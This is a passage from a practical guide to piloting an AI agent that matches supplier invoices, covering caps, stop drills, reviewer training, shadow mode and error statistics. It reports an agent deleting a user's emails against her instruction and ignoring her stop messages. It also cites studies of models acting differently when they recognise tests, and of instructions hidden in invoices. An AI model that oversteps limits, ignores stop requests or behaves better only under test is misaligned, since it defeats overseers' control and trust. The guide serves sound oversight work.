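An action that is harmless once can do damage when the agent repeats it thousands of times. If the agent gets stuck repeating a query every two seconds from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., it will make 25,200 requests before anybody arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "sponge attacks", in which somebody deliberately makes an agent waste computing power or tool calls. They recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

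The figures in the table are illustrative, and the wholesaler should adjust them after the first few days.

| Quantity | Normal level | Cap | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges from the model's vendor | £2 a day | £10 a day | The vendor refuses further requests |
| Proposed matches | 15 a day | 30 a day | The agent stops until the IT manager restarts it |
| Tool calls for one invoice | 4 | 15 | A clerk takes over the invoice |
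| Time on one invoice | 1 minute | 5 minutes | A clerk takes over the invoice |
| Refused tool calls | 0 | 3 in a row | The agent stops and the IT manager gets an alert |

A cap too close to the normal level will interrupt legitimate work, especially at the end of the month, when many invoices arrive together. The firm should base the cap on its busiest recent day, not an average one.

The software around the model should do the counting, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop after 15 calls. Daily totals also have to carry over between sessions, or the agent could get a new allowance each time somebody restarted it. Spending caps are safest in the vendor's account settings, where they still apply if a thief uses the key elsewhere. Willison similarly advises programmers that any credential an agent can see should belong to an account that is separate from live systems and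 has a strict spending limit.

The daily cap on an action and the time it takes to notice an error together determine how much harm can build up. If the agent later gets permission to send five queries a day, and a supplier would complain about a bad one within two days, the firm risks about ten bad messages. A cap does not make payments safe enough for a first trial, because with a limit of £1,000 a day and an error that takes 20 working days to notice, the firm could lose £20,000.

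Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause errors. If it has recorded a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, somebody may pay the invoice again. In the trial, the agent should save each proposal in a single step at the end, so an interruption leaves no half-finished match for a clerk to accept.

The cap on refused calls can also help detect an attack. Claude Code returns to manual approval after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. At the wholesaler, three refusals in a row might mean the agent has a faulty tool or is following instructions hidden in an invoice. The IT manager should read the log and the invoice before restarting the agent.

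## How staff learn what the agent does

In the November trial, two clerks check every match the agent proposes. They need to learn which invoices it handles well, what its mistakes look like, how to read its record of actions, how to word a request with clear limits, and how to stop it. The trial is a good time to learn this because a slow or clumsy check wastes only a few minutes.

### Trust that matches reliability

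In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people rely on machines, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's match without opening the order. A clerk who distrusts the agent may still rely on it at the end of the month, when there is no time to check its proposals.

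Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A clerk at the wholesaler who redoes every match from scratch also trusts the agent too little.

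Clerks need to know how reliable the agent is on each kind of invoice, as well as on average. In the invented test of 100 synthetic invoices, the agent handled 85 correctly, including all 30 plain invoices, but failed on four of the ten currency errors. A clerk who expected it to be right 85 per cent of the time on every kind of invoice would check plain invoices too much and foreign currencies too little. Clerks therefore need both what Lee and See call "resolution", which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "functional specificity", which is how far it distinguishes between a system's functions.

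### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

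Training in AI does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), or about 28 points lower on the three cases with errors if the other cases were unaffected. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI advice and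 no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 trained physicians worked through six cases, again with three faulty recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the gain may have come simply from the traffic light flagging the wrong answers. The wholesaler could try a simpler version by printing the agent's test record beside each proposal, such as "missed 4 of 10 currency errors".

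Both randomised trials tested a chat assistant, which gives advice but takes no actions. An agent's work is harder to review because there are more steps to check.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one task, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

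The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With the new display, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77 per cent, compared with 73), but participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). With only 12 people these figures are rough, but they give a reason not to judge a review screen by how much the clerks like it.

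Involving people earlier doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Participants who could edit the plan and step into its execution corrected some errors, and results sometimes improved. Their trust still did not match the agent's performance, partly because a wrong plan can look plausible. Involvement also took more mental effort and made the plan worse on some tasks.

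People can work hard at supervising an agent and still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents that wrote code. They tested the code and looked at its results but did not make the check that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A confident clerk may therefore be no more reliable than a hesitant one, so the wholesaler has to measure how well its clerks catch faults.

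### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes over hundreds of sessions with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action in advance to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

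The figures fit that reading, but also others. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

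A usage log cannot show whether the trust was deserved, because it records that a user approved an action automatically but not whether a careful reader would have rejected it. An interruption doesn't prove that the agent was wrong either. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of interruptions, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To judge trust, a firm has to know the right answer in each case, as the wholesaler does for the synthetic invoices.

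Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. These figures come from the company's own record of people and agents working together, not from a trial of training. The models and the product improved over the same months, so it is impossible to tell how much the staff learned.

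Invoice clerks may shift to monitoring an agent more slowly than programmers do. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Exercises for the first users

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a course for second-year medical students that pairs a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with practice on a custom-built chatbot. The wholesaler could follow the same order, with a half-hour talk and then a day of practice on the synthetic invoices.

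Clerks learn which types of invoice the agent handles well by predicting its results. Each clerk looks at 30 invoices of different types and writes down how likely the agent is to get each one right. The clerk sees the agent's proposal and the correct answer only after making the prediction. The finance manager then compares each clerk's average prediction for each type with the agent's results. If a clerk's predictions average 90 per cent for currency errors and the agent gets 60 per cent right, the clerk overtrusts it on that type by 30 points. The clerks should repeat the exercise when the vendor changes the model.

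To learn what the agent's errors look like, the clerks check ten proposals, some of them wrong. For each one, they write down which record would prove it wrong before they open any records, and then open that one. This gives them practice in the step that participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left out. For example, a duplicate invoice with a new number can match both the order and the delivery record. Comparing the three documents will never expose the duplicate, but searching for earlier invoices on the same order will.

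The agent's log shows each tool it called, the details it passed and the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, so the clerks need to be able to read the log too. They should trust what a tool returned more than what the model wrote about it. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the agent reported adding three items to a shopping basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. The IT manager prepares six practice logs. In two of them, the agent's final message mentions a delivery check that is missing from the tool calls. The clerks have five minutes to find those two logs.

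A bounded request names the records, the action, the point at which to stop and what to report. "Sort out the olive oil invoices" does none of this. A better version is "For invoice 212 only, find the order, compare quantities and prices, and save a proposal. If no order matches, say so and stop." Each clerk rewrites five vague requests and swaps them with a colleague, who looks for anything the wording still allows the agent to do that the author would not want. The IT manager then runs each version three times in the sandbox to see which gives more consistent results.

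Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the agent another instruction, which it may not follow. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases where the user's objection reached the agent but did not restore human control. Staff therefore need to practise using a control that stops the agent whatever the model does.

For the drill, the IT manager sets the agent to work on a long batch of dummy invoices and signals when the clerk doesn't expect it. The log records the times.

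| Interval | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From the signal to the stop command | Whether the clerk can find the control | 18 seconds |
| From the stop command to the agent's last action | Whether the control works | 6 seconds |
| From the last action to the clerk's confirmation | Whether the clerk checks the log | 40 seconds |

If the agent calls a tool every two seconds, it makes about 12 more calls between the signal and its last action. The firm could aim to keep the first two intervals under 30 seconds in total. The clerk should then repeat the drill with a fallback, such as shutting down the hosted desktop, instead of the usual stop button. Closing a window may not stop the agent, because some agents run on the vendor's servers. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for even a quick clerk to stop it, so a firm that runs stop drills still needs to withhold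 dangerous actions from the agent.

The clerks also have to know when to use the control. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 1,403 errors by agents working on websites, documents and spreadsheets. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 per cent, without help, and in 172 of those cases they gave no visible sign that they had noticed the error. A clerk who stopped the agent at every error would often interrupt it when it was about to correct itself. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may recover more often. In the November trial the agent can only save proposals, so a clerk can usually let it finish an invoice. The clerk should stop it at once if it tries to open something unrelated to the task or keeps repeating the same call.

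### A shared log of failures

Each clerk will see only half of the agent's mistakes, so the team needs one shared list of them. A spreadsheet is enough if adding an entry takes less than a minute.

| Invoice | What the agent did | Right answer | How a clerk noticed | Seriousness (1–5) | Ease of noticing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | Matched €740 to an order for £740 | Flag the currency | Saw the symbol on the invoice | 3 | 4 |
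| 131 | Accepted a second bill for one delivery | Flag the earlier invoice | Remembered the first bill | 4 | 1 |

The last two columns follow the survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which asks people how serious each type of failure was and how easy it was to notice. The clerk found the error on invoice 131 only by luck. Entries like this are the most useful in the log because they show which faults the usual checks don't cover. The clerks could spend 15 minutes on the log each Friday and add a check for each of these faults. They should also record their own mistakes, and the finance manager must not use the entries to assess anybody's performance, or the clerks will stop making them.

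The log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 152 of the 695 classified failures went undetected at the time. The wholesaler can estimate its own undetected errors by having both clerks check the same proposals without conferring. Suppose one finds eight errors, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second clerk found four of the first clerk's eight, which suggests that the second clerk catches about half of all errors. The second clerk's six errors would then be half of the total, so there are about 12. The clerks found ten between them, so they missed about two. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

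### Planted errors

A more direct measure is to plant errors and count how many the clerks catch. Over the four weeks, the finance manager could secretly alter 20 of the agent's 300 proposals, for example by linking one to the wrong order or removing a warning about a duplicate. The manager keeps the originals and restores them after the clerk decides, before anyone pays an invoice.

Suppose the clerks catch 14 of the 20, a detection rate of 70 per cent. With so few cases the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the 95 per cent interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

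(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent.

If the agent errs in 4 per cent of cases and the clerks catch 70 per cent of those errors, 1.2 per cent of cases (0.04 × 0.30) pass with an error. On 1,500 invoices a month, that is 18 invoices, or about 9 or 31 at the ends of the interval. A score of 17 out of 20 the following month would be weak evidence of improvement, because a team whose true rate was still 70 per cent would do at least that well about one time in nine.

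The finance manager should also count the correct proposals that the clerks rejected, because a clerk who rejected every proposal would catch all 20 planted errors but be useless as a reviewer.

Errors planted to test the clerks' checking have to resemble the agent's own. Suppose the clerks caught all ten planted wrong quantities but only four of ten planted disguised duplicates, which is 70 per cent overall. If three-quarters of the agent's real errors are disguised duplicates, the clerks will catch only 55 per cent of all its errors (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4). With an agent that makes errors in 4 per cent of cases, 1.8 per cent of cases will then pass with an error. The failure log is the best source of realistic errors to plant.

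A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers find the same errors hard to catch. With ten easy errors and ten hard ones, as above, two clerks would together catch all the easy ones and 64 per cent of the hard ones, or 82 per cent overall. If each caught 70 per cent of errors independently, they would together catch 91 per cent. It may be better to add a search for earlier invoices than a second person doing the same check.

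An announced test probably overstates how vigilant clerks are day to day, because clerks who know there are errors look for them and take their time. Errors are also usually frequent enough in a short test to keep people alert. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half of the outputs were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. Many redid the task to check the answer, but several said they would not check so thoroughly in everyday life, and one admitted being able to "shut [their] brain off when using these systems".

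The finance manager should tell the clerks before the trial that some proposals will contain planted errors, but not when or how many. Keeping them secret might give a more realistic result, but the clerks could reasonably feel tricked when they found out. Even a general warning may make the clerks more careful, so the firm should treat 70 per cent as optimistic for a busy day in March.

### Whether a safe trial teaches complacency

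A sceptical manager might object that clerks will watch the agent succeed for weeks in a setting where mistakes do no harm, then bring relaxed habits to live work. At an error rate of 4 per cent, there is a 66 per cent chance that a clerk's first ten proposals are all correct, and a clerk who checks seven or eight a day will see an error only about once every three working days.

The radiologists also started with ten correct suggestions and later followed wrong ones. But all of them started this way, so the experiment cannot show that early success caused the later deference. The rise in automatic approval that Anthropic reported could reflect either complacency or well-founded trust. The objection is plausible but unproven, and the wholesaler can reduce the risk with little effort.

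Adding 20 planted errors to the 12 or so the agent makes by itself would raise the error rate from one proposal in 25 to about one in nine. Some planted errors should appear on the first day, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience of a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Too many of them would make the agent seem worse than it is. The finance manager should therefore tell the clerks about each planted error soon after they decide on it, and leave it out of the agent's results.

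Rotating reviewers limits how long anyone spends approving one correct match after another. The two clerks could alternate each week between checking proposals and other work. New reviewers bring fresh attention but don't know how the agent usually behaves, so each should complete the exercises and read the failure log before taking a turn.

Clerks keep their ability to recognise a wrong match by practising without the agent. Once a fortnight, each clerk could match a day's invoices by hand before seeing the agent's proposals. If this takes five minutes an invoice instead of two, 15 invoices will take an extra 45 minutes. The agent's proposals can't influence the clerk's answers, so any disagreement may reveal an error that the ordinary check would have missed.

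## Judging the trial and widening access

By the end of November, the wholesaler will have results on 300 redacted invoices. It must then decide how far those results apply to the 1,500 invoices it handles every month, and whether to give the agent more access. An incident from February 2026 shows the risk of inferring too much from a good trial.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, spent weeks using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox before giving it her real one. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Between 6.00 and 6.03 p.m. she sent it four messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it continued to issue commands. She stopped it by running to the computer it was on and shutting down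 its processes.

Yue blames compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the surrounding software replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. The agent had worked well on the test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. By her account, the shorter version left out her instruction, so the agent still had the job of clearing out emails but not the condition attached to it.

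Her account is the only evidence for this cause, and she was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand but might have missed something.

Sources also differ on how many emails Yue lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, says she lost over 200, and Windows Central reports "hundreds". Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Yue's screenshot includes a plan to delete everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. That fits a large partial deletion better than an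 empty inbox, though it doesn't show how many emails were deleted.

Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved the approval rule in its memory. But the saved rule was another written instruction, which the agent could also fail to follow. If its email connection had not allowed deletion, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Another thousand successful runs on the small inbox would not have revealed a fault that appears only in a large one. The wholesaler can largely avoid this fault by starting a new session for each invoice. Before live use, the IT manager should also run the largest batch a clerk might submit at once, perhaps 200 month-end invoices, and check that the agent is still following its instructions by the end of the batch.

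### What differs in live use

TechTarget's *AI demos are not enterprise deployment plans* cites a Deloitte report that found pilots can run with small teams, cleaner data and isolated environments. The wholesaler's trial has all three.

| Difference | November trial | Live use | A test the firm can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 15 invoices a day | About 70 a day, more at the end of the month | Submit the largest plausible batch |
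| Disorder | Standardised names and a complete set of linked records | Misspelt names, superseded orders, late delivery records | Leave some records uncorrected |
| Hostile text | Ten planted instructions; file conversion may remove others | Attackers can try repeatedly and change their wording | Plant newly worded instructions |
| Colleagues | Two trained clerks, and nobody else edits the copies | Buyers amend orders while the agent works, and untrained staff make requests | Change an order halfway through a run |
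| Time | Four weeks | New models, new suppliers, seasonal peaks and tired reviewers | Repeat the tests every quarter |

Two case studies in Singapore's framework describe how agents handled long or disorderly material. Google and three Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent coped well with prompts in varied languages and formats but had difficulty reproducing longer responses accurately. Cyber Sierra, which makes an agent that fills in security questionnaires, found that the agent gave inaccurate answers when its files contained several versions of a document, some of them expired. The company then organised the documents so that the agent received only current ones. The wholesaler has the same problem if a buyer revises an order and both versions stay on file.

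IMDA recommends testing in an environment as close as possible to the live one, but warns against giving an agent tools with real-world effects too early. A firm can test the agent with realistic data and workloads well before giving it realistic permissions.

### Whether the agent recognises a test

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues measured this ability, known as evaluation awareness, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The score was the chance that a random test would be rated more likely to be a test than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised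 tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed a chat.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models took fewer covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information, when they were more aware of being tested. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies.

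It is much less clear whether this matters for an ordinary business trial. The second study set up situations that might lead a model to hide something, but there is no obvious reason why an agent matching invoices would do better work when it is being tested. It could still take fewer shortcuts when a case looks like a test, but neither study measured that.

The November trial contains an obvious clue that it is a test, because no real company has a name like "Supplier 3f9a61c2". The wholesaler could replace such codes with plausible invented names. To measure the effect of such clues, it could also run 100 invoices twice, once with realistic names and once with names such as "Test Supplier 14", and compare the errors, though 100 pairs would be enough to detect only a large difference.

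### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent works on real cases beside the existing process, and the software records its proposals without carrying them out. For the wholesaler, each invoice would go through these steps:

1. An invoice arrives, and a clerk matches it in the accounting system as usual.
2. The redaction script puts a copy in the agent's workspace, along with the order and delivery records as they stood before the clerk's decision.
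3. The agent saves its proposal where the clerk can't see it.
4. A program compares the two answers.
5. The finance manager settles each disagreement from the original records, without knowing which answer came from the agent.
6. The finance manager also checks a sample of the cases where the clerk and the agent agreed, because both may have missed the same disguised duplicate.

In the November trial, by contrast, the clerks see the agent's proposal before they decide. If they accept a wrong match, the firm counts it as correct. Shadow mode removes this influence and also measures the clerks' own error rate, which the firm probably doesn't know. The clerks do their normal work, so the main extra work is settling disagreements. If they differ from the agent on 6 per cent of 1,500 invoices, that is 90 cases a month, or seven and a half hours at five minutes each.

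Unlike synthetic tests, shadow mode exposes the agent to what suppliers actually send, including combinations such as a credit note in euros for a delivery that arrived in two parts. But rare faults take a long time to show up this way, so the wholesaler still needs its synthetic set.

Shadow mode's main limitation is that it doesn't show the consequences of the agent's own actions. Suppose Bellini Foods has two open orders for 40 cases of olive oil, and the agent matches October's invoice to November's order. In shadow mode, the clerk records the correct match, so November's order is still open when the next invoice arrives, and the agent matches that one correctly. In live use, November's order would already appear billed, so the agent might reject the valid November invoice as a duplicate and delay the supplier's payment. Shadow mode also can't show how suppliers would reply to the agent's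 queries.

The agent reads real data in shadow mode, so the limits on disclosure still apply. Processing all 1,500 invoices sends the model's vendor five times as much text each month as the November trial did, including any identifiers that redaction missed. An agent with a web tool could also leak those identifiers, even though nobody carries out its proposals.

### What 300 clean invoices prove

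The finance manager should define a serious error before looking at any results, because afterwards it will be tempting to reclassify an awkward mistake as minor. For the wholesaler, a serious error could be a proposal that, if a clerk accepted it, would make the firm pay the wrong amount, pay the wrong supplier or pay twice.

Suppose the agent makes no serious errors on 300 invoices. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For n cases,

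p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. For 300 cases, the bound is about 1 per cent, so the trial is compatible with up to 15 serious errors a month in live use. The true rate may be much lower, but the trial can't show that.

| Invoices checked | Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Equivalent in 1,500 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 15 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 24 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | 31 |
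| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 or 2 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 4 |

Bounding the serious error rate at 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 clean cases. Collecting them would take ten months at November's pace, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. Running shadow mode on every invoice would shorten this to two months. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 invoices without a serious error.

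The evidence is weaker if errors cluster, for instance if the agent gets every invoice from one supplier wrong. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of invoices per supplier and ρ measures how strongly errors from the same supplier are correlated. With 60 suppliers, five invoices each and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 invoices provide as much evidence as 100 independent ones. The bound rises to about 3 per cent, or 44 invoices a month.

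The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every error. If the clerks catch only 70 per cent of errors, the true rate could still be 1.4 per cent, or 21 invoices a month, even when they find none during the run. If the IT manager changes the agent's instructions in the third week, the first two weeks' results come from a different system.

Increasing the sample size does not cover conditions that the sample leaves out. Yue could have calculated a very low bound from her test inbox, and it would have been correct for small inboxes.

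### A gap of 0.1 percentage points

Adnan Masood, chief AI architect at the technology company UST, proposed a much stricter standard in Private Banker International. He said firms should keep read-only access, sandboxed pilots and human sign-off until an agent's precision is within 0.1 percentage points of human analysts', and that they should measure the gap through blind tests on live data, in which the judges don't know which results came from the agent.

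Suppose precision here means the share of cases handled correctly, and that the agent and the analysts each make errors in about 1 per cent of cases. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and d is the gap. With both rates at 0.01 and d at 0.001, n is about 155,000. This gives the firm an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a gap of 0.1 points, with the customary 95 per cent confidence, if the agent and the analysts are in fact equally good. The wholesaler would need 310,000 invoices for the two groups, which would take it 17 years to receive.

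Shadow mode reduces the number of invoices needed because the clerk and the agent handle the same ones, so an invoice affects the comparison only if exactly one of them gets it wrong. If that happens on 0.5 per cent of invoices, about 39,000 would be enough, or 26 months' worth. A large bank might process that many transactions in a day, so Masood's standard is feasible for some firms.

A firm that waits for a measured gap below 0.1 points without considering sample size could easily approve an agent that is less accurate than its clerks. If the clerks' true error rate is 1 per cent, the agent's is 2 per cent and the firm tests 300 cases of each, the agent has about a one in five chance of making no more errors than the clerks and passing. Masood gives no reason for choosing 0.1, and the number probably matters less than his advice to keep human sign-off in the meantime.

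The wholesaler would do better to set a limit on serious errors for each type of invoice. About 2,640 of every 3,000 live invoices are plain and correct. If the agent handles all of those without a serious error, the upper bound on its serious error rate for plain invoices is just over 0.1 per cent. The same 3,000 would include only about 15 currency errors, and if the agent handles all of those without a serious error, the upper bound is still 18 per cent. The firm could then trust the agent further with plain invoices while clerks keep checking every invoice in a foreign currency.

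### Proposals for widening access

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, sorts agents into five levels of readiness. The last column of the table applies them to the wholesaler.

| Level | What the agent may do | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| 0, experimental | Work in a sandbox without live access, sensitive data or tools that change anything | Matching synthetic invoices |
| 1, assisted | Find and summarise approved information | Looking up orders for a clerk |
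| 2, supervised | Prepare actions for a person to approve | Placing proposed matches in the clerks' live queue |
| 3, controlled | Carry out limited actions within set boundaries | Recording plain matches |
| 4, assured | Carry out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with records that allow the firm to reconstruct each decision | Recording most matches |

Sure recommends that most firms begin at levels 1 and 2. Each level covers both where an agent works and how much it may do, so some trials don't fit a single level. The November trial runs in a sandbox, as at level 0, but it uses real records and prepares matches for approval, as at level 2.

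CAGE-1 also includes a useful test. In an invented case, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment when anything above $50,000 needs a second approval. The software must hold the payment and record why. The tester then adds the approval and resubmits the same request, which should now go through. The wholesaler could do this with a query to a dummy supplier, to confirm that the approval gate blocks unapproved messages and releases approved ones. Sure gives the finance agent's controls much higher scores with CAGE-1 than without it, but acknowledges that the cases are illustrative, so the scores are not evidence that the framework works.

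*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a three-phase checklist. Before deployment, a firm should record the agent's steps, identify its likely failures, set acceptance criteria, run complete tasks in a staging environment, and arrange human oversight and rollback. In early deployment, it should set alerts for unusual sequences of steps and give users a way to report failures. Later, it should turn what it learns into reusable instructions for the agent and report how thorough its tests were.

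The checklist draws on research into how agents fail, but Huo and colleagues do not report testing it. They acknowledge that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. In one study they cite, only 7 to 8 per cent of the tests in open-source agent projects covered matters such as security and performance. Their advice to have the agent learn from experience needs care, because each new lesson changes the system the firm has tested. They accept that learned skills can be wrong or contradict one another.

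GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has rolled out coding agents in phases. According to IMDA, it introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech staff could use the agents, and only on low-risk systems with less access to data. They could not connect the agents to MCP servers, which link agents to outside tools and data through a common standard.

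During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, tested its safeguards with simulated attacks, and tried a way to connect approved servers from a sandbox. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA described it, extends access to developers in other government agencies, then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers are also the first to get connections to approved outside tools, starting with the design tool Figma.

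Based on what it learned in the first phase, GovTech fixed problems with network settings and replaced a complicated container setup with the sandboxes built into the coding tools. It also let agents run some commands inside a sandbox without approval, because constant requests were tiring the people who approved them.

The GovTech case study is the only one of the three proposals that describes a real rollout, so it is the best guide to the practical difficulties. It doesn't prove that phasing prevents harm, because it gives no count of errors or incidents in either phase and no comparison with an agency that moved faster. GovTech's users are also programmers, who can test an agent's code before releasing it. For the wholesaler, the strongest argument for going in stages is still that a mistake affects fewer invoices when the agent handles fewer of them.

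Koch and Wellbrock suggest a sequence that suits a small firm better. A "read-first" agent searches, compares and drafts. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares records for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent handles narrowly defined cases alone and passes every deviation to a person. The sequence avoids the confusion in CAGE-1's levels because it describes only what the agent may do, but it is also untested.

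### The pilot contract

An article on the legal site Mondaq compares a pilot to vetting a job candidate and says the contract with the vendor should define the task, the data and tools the agent may use, and the actions it may take. The contract should also set minimum levels of performance and settle who measures them, against which baseline, and how to count failed or excluded cases. For example, if the agent gives up on 30 of 300 invoices and makes nine errors on the rest, the vendor could report 97 per cent accuracy by leaving out the 30, while the firm has 261 correct matches out of 300, or 87 per cent.

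The contract should also require logs that let the wholesaler reconstruct what the agent did, and forbid the vendor from expanding the agent's access or autonomy without written approval. The wholesaler should ask for notice of every change to the model, since a new version may invalidate the trial's results. As Mondaq points out, such terms mostly decide who pays for a failure and don't prevent it. A small customer may also have to accept a large vendor's standard terms. If the vendor won't promise notice of changes, the wholesaler will have to retest more often.

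The evaluation should also cover costs. Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to match an invoice by hand and two minutes to check the agent's proposal. At 1,500 invoices a month, the agent saves 75 hours. If it fails on 4 per cent of them and the clerk has to start again, the saving falls to 70 hours, worth £1,050 at £15 an hour. The model's vendor would charge about £200 at the trial's rate of £2 for 15 invoices. The remaining £850 has to cover any licence and the IT manager's time. The contract should fix the price of live use before the pilot starts, while the firm can still easily withdraw.

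The pilot should not move to live use automatically, so the wholesaler should remove any clause that turns it into a subscription unless somebody cancels.

### Pausing, rolling back and retesting

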